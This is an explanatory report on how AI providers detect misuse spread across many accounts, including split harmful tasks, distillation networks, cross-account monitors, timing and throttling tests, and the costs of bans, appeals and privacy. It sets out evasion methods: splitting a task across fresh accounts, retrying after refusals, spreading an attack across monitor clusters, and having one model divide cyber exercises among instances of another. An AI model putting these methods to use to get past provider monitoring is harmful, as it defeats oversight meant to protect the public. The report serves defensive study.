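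### Why it matters who the ordinary customers are

The 17.54% of benign requests blocked applies when ordinary requests also come from unfamiliar accounts. The share falls to about 0.80% if all the benign requests for a part come from one regular, recognisable source and the attack comes from accounts the provider has never seen. The defender can then choose one part of each task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar source. The regular source loses one request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 requests, because the defender recognises it after that.

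The two calculations use the same tasks, parts and requests, and differ only in how the honest customers are grouped. The pattern "new account that requests any of A to E" relies on the same information. A provider whose sensitive requests come mostly from long-standing business customers has a much easier problem than one whose customers are mostly newcomers.

Real traffic presumably lies in between. Sun and colleagues drew 800 random groupings of the benign requests and allowed the defender to block 1% of those requests. In the median case, 80% of attacks still succeeded against a defender that blocked unfamiliar sources. The 5th percentile was 36% and the 95th was 91%, so a provider would have to measure its own traffic to know what share of attacks would succeed.

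These figures all assume that the operator gets only one attempt at each part. Under the most favourable grouping and the 1% limit, an attack's success rate rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. This rise depends partly on how refusals are counted. Honest customers also retry when they are refused, and each further refusal uses up more of the 1%. If the provider counts each refused customer only once, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts, but the provider must then refuse that customer on every retry.

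An operator can also learn by seeing which requests get through, but the provider can't tell from a blocked request whether it came from an attacker or an honest customer.

### Ten policies and two limits

The researchers also tested ten policies, including a baseline that blocks nothing. Each policy could block at most 1% of the benign requests for the same parts and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows results for some of these policies in the main test with one attempt. It also includes a hypothetical defender that knows who combines the answers.

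| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Benign requests for the same parts that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering similar requests from all accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a summary of related earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact list of the parts released to each linked group | 100% | 0% |
| Exact list of the parts released to all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
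| Imaginary defender that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows are the most informative because those defenders all recognise every part without error and differ only in whose requests they add together. Keeping a separate list for each group misses the attack, since the operator uses a new account for each part. Pooling everybody's requests stops the attack but treats unrelated users as if they were working together. With the right grouping, the defender makes no mistakes.

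Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for the parts from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so recognising the parts was not the main difficulty for the practical policies either. However, none of the policies that stayed within the limits was reliably more likely to block the operator's request than an honest customer's request for the same part.

No policy both met the limits and reliably stopped attacks. In an easier setting, a policy that matched requests to a catalogue of known parts met both limits and stopped every attack when the operator tried only once, but a second attempt raised the attack's success rate to about 99%. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them at the second.

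### How far to trust these figures

The percentages come from an artificial experiment, but the argument that identical logs lead to identical decisions doesn't depend on it. All the tasks are synthetic and belong to one field. A language-model pipeline wrote the benign requests, so their number per part, from 10 to 53, reflects how many variants it produced rather than how many customers want that function. D is a sum of these numbers, so the 17.54% is a poor guide to how many benign requests would be affected at a real provider. For instance, a dangerous biology task might have a part that almost nobody else requests, and protecting that task would then affect far fewer benign requests.

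The artificial requests also had a flaw in that every benign one began with the same 162 characters, which the attack requests lacked. Several scoring methods could tell the two apart almost perfectly because of this irrelevant difference. After Sun and colleagues found and removed the text, the methods did little better than guessing. Their main comparison avoided the problem anyway, because it rotated which request for each part counted as the operator's.

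That rotation is also the most debatable choice. It represents an operator whose requests look exactly like other people's and have nothing in common with one another, whereas Brown and colleagues expected the opposite when they built their 2026 detector. Each description could fit some operators, and one well-documented case, ScopeCreep, is not enough to say which is more typical.

The practical policies might improve with better models, since four of them relied on a judge with only two billion parameters. A better judge would recognise parts more accurately, but the policies with exact lists already recognised them perfectly and still either missed the attacks or blocked more than a fifth of the benign requests.

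Whether a fifth is too many depends on what the provider compares it with. If the running example's provider handles 10 million requests a week, the 1,000 benign requests for A to E are 0.01% of them, and blocking 22% of those would affect about 220 requests. A provider might well accept that for a task that could kill many people. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, where benign requests for the parts made up 0.06% of harmless traffic, pooling everything would lead to the refusal of about 0.016% of all harmless requests. But the refusals fall on people who work in the relevant field, and each additional task on the list leads to more refusals.

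Pattern mining examines a week of traffic after the fact and gives an investigator a list of accounts. It doesn't have to block anything, so a mistake wastes some of the investigator's time but doesn't deny a customer an answer. Waiting also lets a defender flag fewer benign requests. On the same set of requests, a defender that had to decide as each one arrived blocked 22.4% of the benign ones, while one that could see all of them first would have needed to block 17.1%. The drawback is that by the end of the week, the operator already has all five answers.

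## What other evidence can tie the accounts together?

A provider that knew which accounts belonged to one operator could read all five parts of a split task together. The requests may not show which accounts share an operator, but the operator also has to pay for the accounts, connect to them from somewhere and run software that decides which account sends each request. Each of these activities can produce linkage, meaning evidence that several accounts have the same operator.

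### Payment, network and device records

The simplest evidence linking accounts is something few strangers share, such as a payment card, a network address or a device. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it reported in February 2026 by matching network addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Investigators traced the metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For the reseller account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had used.

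Shared prompt templates can link accounts when payment and network evidence is weak. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and connections routed through ordinary homes, but Khilar notes that the fixed prompt still linked the campaign's accounts.

Linkage can miss accounts that belong together and join accounts that don't. A stolen API key, for example, points to the victim's card and company instead of the thief's. False links can arise because colleagues share an office network, students share a university network, and customers of one privacy service may all appear at the same IP address.

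False links are a serious problem because there are so many pairs of accounts. The running example's 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, and only 1,225 of those pairs are between two of the 50 colluding accounts. A rule that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links, about four times the number of true links it could find.

Merging every chain of linked accounts makes this much worse. If the errors fall at random and each account has two false links on average, about 80% of all accounts end up in one group, even though the rule is wrong about only one pair in 50,000. Real errors cluster in offices and universities, so the merged groups would probably be smaller, but they would still be useless as evidence of a single operator.

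Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false matches. If a card rule and a network rule each wrongly match one pair in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will match for only about 50 unrelated pairs. The errors are not independent for colleagues who share an office network and a company card.

Providers don't seem to publish how often they link accounts wrongly. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed the ban in about 1,700 cases, or roughly 3%. This figure is only a loose indication of linking errors, because the bans had many causes and some people who are wrongly banned never appeal.

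### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder to open extra accounts. When OpenAI introduced them for organisations using its API, one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now sets a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person, according to its *API Organization Verification*. It may ask for a physical ID, a selfie or business documents before it opens certain models and features. Customers who fail can keep the access they already have, so the checks protect only the products that require them.

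Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, which the company Persona carries out. Anthropic asks for them when customers want certain capabilities and during routine platform reviews. It can also require them after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who customers are and to meet legal and safety obligations. It is unclear whether that includes comparing documents across accounts to find people who use several.

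Limiting each person to one account hinders large campaigns most. A network like Moonshot's would need 5,380 people willing to prove their identity, while a task split into five parts would need only five. Identity checks are therefore least effective against small campaigns, which are also the hardest to detect in the traffic.

Verification also confirms only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. A verified reseller can serve dozens of unverified customers, and a stolen key may belong to someone who passed every check. Banned operators can also return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life-science researchers, its operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. Still, Sun and colleagues include costly identities among the few measures that could change their pessimistic results, which assume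 that new accounts are easy to get.

### What companies tell one another

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share information about threats. The forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to help detect distillation, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities.

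A single shared indicator can be very valuable because a provider that tests only one reported template needs far fewer matching accounts than one that searches 10,000 patterns.

However, the public descriptions cover sharing indicators and findings, not jointly searching customers' logs. If an operator sends parts A and B to one provider and parts C, D and E to another, someone has to become suspicious before there is anything to share.

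### Accounts that act in lockstep

Social network researchers have been identifying groups of accounts by their behavior for longer. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes how they moved from looking for individual bots to looking for coordination, because sophisticated operations mixed automated and human-run accounts. Researchers still often refer to three methods from the 2010s.

CopyCatch, from 2013, looks for groups of Facebook users who liked the same pages at around the same times, and counts the users and pages in each group. SynchroTrap, from 2014, compares accounts in pairs and counts their matching actions, meaning the same kind of action on the same object at nearly the same time. It then clusters accounts that match often. FRAUDAR, from 2016, builds a network linking users to the things they review or follow, and looks for a group with unusually many connections per member. Connections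 to popular items count for less, so fraudulent accounts gain little by reviewing those items too.

All three give more weight to repetition. One way to score a pair of accounts is to divide the number of actions they share by the number of distinct actions they took between them. If each account sent 20 different templated requests and 15 match, the score is 15 / (20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6. If one account asked for part A and the other for part B, they share no actions and score zero, as almost any two unrelated accounts would, even though A and B complete each other.

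These methods could still find a split task if the analyst counted something the parts share. If all five accounts used the same rare proxy or named the same target, each would share that action with the other four.

Even repeated campaigns can escape detection if their prompts vary. Khilar tried FRAUDAR on his artificial campaigns and it caught at most 1% of them, possibly because the prompts shared a subject but weren't copies. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) instead looks for accounts that repeatedly take part in manipulation. It ranks them for investigation and leaves the decision to a person. The method may fail when an attack happens only once or when the operator discards accounts after use, which would be a natural way to run a split task.

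### Accounts that take turns

Colluding accounts aren't always busy at the same moment. A campaign's software often has a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next one, perhaps from a different account. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes active. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures this with the ratio

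R = (variance of the group's total requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for the individual accounts).

The ratio R is 1 for independent accounts, above 1 for accounts that are busy at the same time, and below 1 for accounts that take turns. For example, if eight workers are each busy 80% of the time and choose among 40 accounts at random, R is about 0.2, because the total number of busy accounts hardly changes while individual accounts switch on and off.

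The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 20% of a group, the program ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits the group's. In a live test with 742 accounts, it reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several common ways of distributing requests, but only 0.64 to 0.81 for others. The program also found two real relays, with 46 and 56 accounts, in three hours of traffic from a commercial service.

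A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked accounts all belong to the group. In an earlier run with 703 accounts, the AUC for one group of 40 was 0.97, but when Khilar took the 40 top-ranked accounts, only 72% were members. A provider with 100,000 accounts would be ranking about 140 times as many, with more chances to pick the wrong ones.

Unlike most other evidence, timing doesn't depend on the content of the requests, so it could in principle connect part A with part B. But it needs a steady flow of requests, and an account that sends one request and disappears provides almost no data. Khilar also proves that some arrangements produce the same timing as honest customers, so no timing test can tell them apart.

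The program's ranking was most accurate for the accounts of a legitimate company, with an AUC of 1.00. The company spread one queue of work over ten accounts, so the program correctly identified them as sharing software.

### A model that reads several accounts together

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 combines the content of requests from different accounts as the requests arrive. It processes each request in four steps.

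1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** The program compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If none is close enough, it opens a new cluster. Otherwise the conversation joins the nearest one and shifts its centre slightly. The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates, in order of score.
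4. **Escalate.** If the request is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations in related clusters. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to more than a threshold and enough of them are above a minimum. Suppose the program adds the top five scores and the threshold is 2. Five conversations that each score 0.45 add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, although a monitor that read each one alone would not have flagged any of them.

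Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Most requests never reach the final step, and about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model divided cybersecurity exercises among several instances of another. The supervising model solved none of the harder exercises with a standard agent set-up, but 37 to 40% with this help. The researchers then mixed 50 such attacks into ordinary coding-agent and web-chat sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

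With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful traffic, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same rate. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor wrongly flagged 9% when it caught as many attacks. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful traffic, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of the attacks at false-alarm rates of 2.35 to 3.09%.

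These gains are useful, but a 1.47% refusal rate is high. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt about 14,700 of them. Since the standard monitor already caught 55%, many of the parts must have looked suspicious individually, and clustering mostly added up those weak signals.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. They found that differences in vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks well, because people reused variants of the same prompt across sessions and accounts.

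### Why another test reached the opposite verdict

Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of this monitor on split tasks. It stopped no attacks within their limits on blocking harmless requests. The two experiments rested on very different assumptions.

| | Brown and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | coding-agent and web-chat sessions | about 31 benign requests for each part, plus unrelated prompts |
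| What distinguishes the operator's requests | weak signs of a common objective | nothing |
| What the monitor reads | the agent's context, including its actions | requests only |
| Harmless traffic it blocks | 1.47% of conversations in the main comparison | at most 1% of requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated ones |
| After a refusal | the attack counts as caught | the operator can try again in some tests |

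The harmless traffic probably matters most. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, few ordinary users did what the attackers did, so a cluster of suspicious conversations was likely to contain an attack. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a cluster of requests for part A came almost entirely from honest customers. The adapted monitor recognised requests for the parts well but, like the other policies in that test, could not distinguish the operator's requests from honest ones.

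The limits on false alarms also differ. The rates aren't directly comparable because Brown and colleagues counted conversations, while Sun and colleagues counted requests. Still, a monitor that interrupts 1.47% of harmless conversations might well exceed a 0.5% limit.

Both results can therefore be right. A provider should expect something closer to Brown and colleagues' result when the parts of a task carry traces of the same target and few honest customers would attempt the task. Sun and colleagues' result is the better guide when many customers request the parts in similar words. The provider can check which case applies by counting how many ordinary accounts fall into the same clusters as a known campaign.

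### Slowing accounts down to see where the work goes

A provider can also experiment on accounts it already suspects. Khilar proposes limiting how fast these accounts can send requests (throttling) in randomly chosen weeks. If the same operator controls other accounts, its software may move the delayed work to them.

In his simulation, a coin toss decided whether the provider throttled the suspected group in each of 12 weeks. The program took the 50 other accounts whose requests were most similar to the group's and compared their activity in throttled and unthrottled weeks. It also compared their activity one week later, in case the group's work took time to move to them. It then repeated the comparison for every other schedule the coin could have produced. There are 4,094 possible schedules, leaving out the two in which every week or no week is throttled. If the real schedule shows a larger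 effect than any other, the p-value is 1/4,094, or about 0.0002.

This test doesn't require users to act independently. Homework deadlines and company scripts can make traffic uneven without invalidating it, because the provider's coin flips don't depend on them. In 120 simulated runs without a campaign, the test gave one false positive at the 1% level, about what chance would produce.

When the suspected group contained about half the colluding accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work outside the group, while campaigns that didn't move it lost 40% of their output. At 10,000 accounts, the suspected group already held all the colluders, so no colluding accounts were left outside it to take over the work.

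Harmless teams also move work between accounts. Many companies use automatic failover, in which software switches to another account when one becomes slow. When Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts with failover and treated half as suspects, the test raised a false alarm in 82 to 98% of runs. The test correctly found that the accounts shared work, but sharing work is not misuse. The provider would also have to slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each detection, and the test takes almost three months.

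In his later paper, Khilar describes a much gentler version. The provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and checks whether the next requests from other accounts also arrive late. In a test under heavy load, a delay of 150 milliseconds raised the median answer time by only 1.2%. But small irregularities in the campaign's own timing can hide the effect, and a company with a shared queue would show the same effect as a campaign.

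Throttling also works poorly for split tasks. The program chose which accounts to watch by their similarity to the suspects, so when it throttled the account with part A, it would have no basis for watching the account with part B. And if each account sends only a few requests, there is little work to move to another account.

### What pattern mining can add

Emerging pattern mining could support these methods by choosing which accounts a more expensive monitor should read, although nobody seems to have tested this on API traffic. In the earlier example of a split task, the pattern "new account that requests any of A to E" matched 70 accounts, 50 of them colluders. The provider could have a language model read those 70 accounts together instead of looking for connections among 100,000.

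A pattern used only to select accounts for further reading doesn't have to pass a strict significance test. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, 10,000 unchanged patterns would produce about ten false candidates if users acted independently. Benign coordination would add more, but a language model could quickly dismiss many of them, for example when the accounts are all working on the same course assignment.

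Brown and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Their monitor performed much better with ten times as much harmless traffic than with 100 times as much, and they note that filtering traffic beforehand helps. A pattern search could do this filtering, but it would discard any campaign that produced no pattern, so the provider would still have to send the monitor some of the traffic that the search filtered out.

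Pattern mining can also show what the accounts in a suspicious group have in common. A cluster of embeddings or a timing score gives an investigator a list of accounts but no readable reason for grouping them. To find a reason, the analyst compares the group's records with those of all other accounts from the same week. A product launch or tax deadline that week affects both sets, so it is less likely to produce a misleading pattern.

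Suppose a monitor has picked out 60 of 100,000 accounts. Of these, 90% write in English, compared with 60% of the others, a ratio of only 1.5. But 45 of the 60 are less than two weeks old and paid with cards from one small issuer, while only 50 of the other 99,940 accounts fit that description. That ratio is about 1,500, which gives the investigator a lead. If the 45 had instead shared a university's email domain and opened their accounts on the first day of term, the same calculation would have suggested a harmless explanation.

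The analyst should leave out the features that the monitor used to group the accounts. If it clustered them by their text, the accounts will share words and topics anyway, so a high ratio for those features doesn't show coordination. Account age, payment and network data are better evidence because the clustering didn't use them.

This comparison can work for groups too small to detect by comparing time windows, which required at least eight accounts for a completely new pattern. If 2% of accounts are new in any week, the chance that five unrelated accounts are all new is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. The calculation again assumes independence, and it applies only if some other method has already grouped the five accounts. For a split task, the accounts might be grouped by a shared card or a cluster of requests about one target.

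## What should a provider do with a flag?

An emerging pattern describes a behavior, and some people who behave that way have done nothing wrong. In the running example, 60 accounts matched the pattern last week, but only 50 of them were colluding. A provider that banned every match would also ban ten ordinary customers.

The growth rate gives a first estimate of how many such bystanders to expect. With a growth rate of 6, about one in six matching accounts would have had the pattern anyway. For "new account that requests any of A to E", with a growth rate of 3.5, the share would be two in seven. The other matches are unexplained, but they could still be students in a class working on an assignment.

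To get from the pattern to a decision, the provider first lists the matching accounts and sets aside those that had the pattern throughout the baseline, since they were working this way before the rise. It should return to them if the campaign proves older than it looked. Next, it looks for groups within the list, such as 15 accounts under one company contract, and checks whether each group has an ordinary explanation. Finally, it uses evidence about each remaining account to decide what to do about it.

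Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar order, in which staff investigate the activity, identify who is behind it, and then ban the accounts. The company identifies who is responsible only "where the evidence allows", so it may sometimes ban accounts without knowing who ran them.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a detector finds 30 of the 50 colluding accounts among 100,000, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,950. The provider then has about 130 flagged accounts, of which about 100 are harmless and only 23% are colluding. Most of the flagged accounts are harmless, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because harmless accounts outnumber colluding ones by about 2,000 to one.

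| Harmless accounts wrongly flagged | Accounts flagged in total | Share that are colluding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,030 | 3% |
| 0.1% | about 130 | 23% |
| 0.01% | about 40 | 75% |

The figures in the table hold only if there is a campaign to find. If a campaign is active in only one week out of ten, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will flag about 1,000 harmless accounts and 30 colluding ones over the ten weeks, so only 3% of its flags will be correct.

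A second, independent piece of evidence can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose that half of the 30 flagged colluders share a payment card or device with another flagged account, but only 1% of the 100 flagged harmless accounts do. Requiring such a link leaves 15 colluders and one harmless account, so 94% of the remaining flags are correct, but the provider loses half of the colluders it had found. And if the 100 harmless accounts all belong to one company that runs a script, nearly all of them will share a card, and the second test will remove almost none of them.

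### What each response costs

Whether to act depends on how likely the account is to be colluding and on what a mistake would cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability that the account is colluding, B is the benefit of acting against a colluder, and C is the harm to an innocent customer. If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, p must be above 90%. If a mistaken warning does only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, 20% is enough. At 23%, the provider could justify a warning but not a ban. For a task that could kill many people, B is so large that a temporary suspension might be reasonable at a much lower probability.

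The obvious first response is to review the flagged accounts. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing 130 accounts would take about 43 hours, or roughly one person's working week. An employee would also read the requests of about 100 innocent customers.

The largest groups are not necessarily the ones to review first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The state-sponsored espionage operation of 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. The score adds ratings for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact, so a zero for one does not reduce the whole score to zero, as it would if they were multiplied. Adding also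 seems right for tasks split across accounts, where a single account may show no sign of harmful intent.

A warning does little harm to an honest customer. OpenAI describes it as a notice that gives the user a chance to change, not a suspension. However, an operator who receives a warning also learns that the provider has noticed something. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on how much violating behavior it sees across their entire API account, so an account that sends one acceptable part of a split task would probably never receive a warning.

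Rate limits would slow heavily used accounts like Alibaba's, but not a network like Moonshot's. An honest company whose product depends on the API could lose service at its busiest hour.

Measures that customers can't see are harder to justify. The American agencies advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but if only 23% of flags are right, most of the accounts that receive worse answers will belong to honest customers, who won't know they have anything to appeal. Anthropic had a related problem with hidden restrictions on using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. It later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restrictions visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

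A mistaken ban is especially harmful when one decision covers a whole organisation. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentinian financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the notice didn't specify which rule Belo had broken, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, apparently because the ban had been a false positive. Public reports don't explain what triggered the ban, so it may have had nothing to do with comparing accounts.

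Individuals can wait longer to get an account back. In October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after he had used its services to study the software of his own television. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), reports that he lost access to about $500 of credit, and that OpenAI restored the account and apologised after 11 days. For a student, an 11-day ban could easily span the deadline that caused the flagged pattern.

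A provider could prevent some of these mistakes by letting teams register standard tests before running them from several accounts. Khilar found that such tests set off his detectors as readily as distillation did. If a test were registered, a reviewer could quickly dismiss the flag. Anthropic has a similar program for security work, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets legitimate defenders continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

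### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer should start with the pattern in plain words and its counts in both windows, for example 60 of 100,000 recent records and 40 of 400,000 earlier ones. The reviewer should also check the count for each baseline week. If the 40 earlier records were split 10, 10, 10 and 10 across the four weeks, a count of 60 last week is very unusual. If they were split 0, 40, 0 and 0, the pattern comes in bursts, and last week may have been another burst.

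The reviewer then needs a list of harmless explanations and a way to check each one. A class assignment should involve accounts from one place and end at the deadline. A company script should come from accounts with a common employer, and a prompt posted online should be easy to find. If none of these explanations fits, the reviewer still needs evidence that the accounts are linked, from data the detector didn't use.

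Reviewers who see only flagged accounts may come to expect guilt. The provider could measure this by adding 20 ordinary accounts to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If a reviewer recommends action against four of them, that reviewer's decisions about the flagged accounts aren't reliable either.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a fairly thorough process for handling flags of possible violence. Trained staff assess a flagged account in context, including its behavior over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts. For OpenAI's services in general, the company's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may review" flagged content.

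A provider probably can't review every account in a large campaign. OpenAI now removes whole networks of accounts used for distillation, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Reviewing 20,000 accounts in a week at 20 minutes each would take about 167 full-time reviewers. Staff presumably review the network as a whole, in which case they should at least check a random sample of its accounts. If 10 of 200 sampled accounts were harmless, a network of 20,000 would contain about 1,000 harmless accounts.

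### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase or say how many bans involved coordinated accounts. The totals also include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country.

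The reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, but this isn't the error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful, rather than just the 42,000 that were reversed. That estimate is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and many of the banned accounts may have been disposable. A provider could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

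OpenAI's moderation page gives no totals for bans or appeals. According to its help pages, the company typically warns users or blocks a response when it detects problematic content, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that many people lost their ChatGPT accounts without warning, and that some thought the cause was a link to an account OpenAI had already banned. OpenAI's support team directed them to the appeal process and did not explain the bans. These reports from November 2026 are hard to reconcile with the help pages, although the bans may have had more to do with shared or resold accounts than with content.

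A customer who learns that its accounts "sent the same template as a group of unrelated accounts" can produce the script and explain who uses it. If the notice mentions only a policy violation, the customer has to guess what to explain. Full details would also help the people running a campaign, so a sensible compromise might be to name the kind of evidence but not the exact pattern or threshold. OpenAI asks people who appeal for the dates when they suspect someone else had access, which should help customers whose stolen keys were used in a campaign.

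When an appeal reveals a harmless explanation, the provider should apply it to the whole group. Suppose it has banned 20 students for sending the same problem. If each has a 3.5% chance of appealing, roughly Anthropic's overall rate, there is a 49% chance that none will. If one appeals and wins, the provider should restore the other 19 accounts too.

### The privacy of pooling everyone's behavior

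A pattern search has to include all customers, because their ordinary behavior is the baseline. Some results could reveal private matters. A pattern that combines a rare illness, a small town and a custody dispute may identify a person even if it contains no name.

A minimum group size reduces this risk. The provider could hide any pattern with fewer than 50 accounts from its analysts, much as Clio discards small groups in general research. Overlapping patterns can defeat the rule. If 60 accounts have items a and b, and 59 of them also paid by card, both groups are large enough to show, but an analyst can subtract one count from the other and learn that one account with a and b paid another way. If the provider has only one customer who doesn't pay by card, the analyst knows who it is. Pattern mining produces thousands of overlapping groups, so the provider would have to limit which ones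 an analyst can compare.

A minimum of 50 would also hide small campaigns. A provider could have the program count everything but show analysts only the patterns and their totals. Analysts would have to record a reason, and have a second person approve it, before looking up the accounts or seeing a pattern below the minimum. OpenAI says that its human reviewers already work in secure systems with limited access to user information.

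When the provider doesn't store a customer's content, the search can still use billing data and account age, but a reviewer can't read the requests to check a flag. The provider should then ask the customer for an explanation before acting, unless the other evidence is very strong. Storing only items instead of text would still raise privacy concerns, because a list of everything a customer asked about is sensitive, and customers who paid for zero retention may not expect the provider to keep one.

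In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such records if they concern identifiable people, even if codes replace the names. It requires a provider to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, delete them when that purpose ends, and not reuse them for an incompatible one. Preventing fraud and protecting a service can be legitimate purposes, but the provider has to weigh them against its users' interests. It generally also has to write an impact assessment before it starts large-scale systematic profiling. The GDPR restricts purely automated decisions that have serious effects on a person, and a batch of 130 bans would still count as automated if a reviewer approved them without reading anything. API providers often process business customers' data on those customers' instructions, so their contracts need to allow this kind of monitoring.

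The EU's Digital Services Act also requires reports on moderation, complaints and automated tools. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of the Claude.ai chat service, so it does not help readers judge bans on the API.

Supporters of population-wide monitoring can argue that narrower monitoring would miss some campaigns. When Khilar tested each account separately, he found almost none of his campaigns. Counting can also be less intrusive than the alternatives, because a program can compare template fingerprints across 100,000 accounts without anybody reading a prompt. Staff then need to read only the few that match.

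The main objection is that the provider searches the records of 99,950 innocent customers to find 50 colluders. People who know this may stop asking about their health or legal problems. The same search could find employees organising a union or sources preparing to contact a journalist, because they too are groups of people who suddenly start doing something new. A provider that sells its own applications could use the search to find and copy a customer's successful product. Khilar adds that pooling everyone's queries can open side channels, which might let an outsider learn about other people's data from how the system reacts.

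These objections are much weaker against a search limited to template fingerprints, account age and payment data, which would probably have been enough to find Alibaba's accounts. They are strongest against recording the topics of every conversation, because topics reveal the most about customers. Topics also barely changed in the split-task example, so recording them would have greatly reduced customers' privacy while providing almost no evidence.
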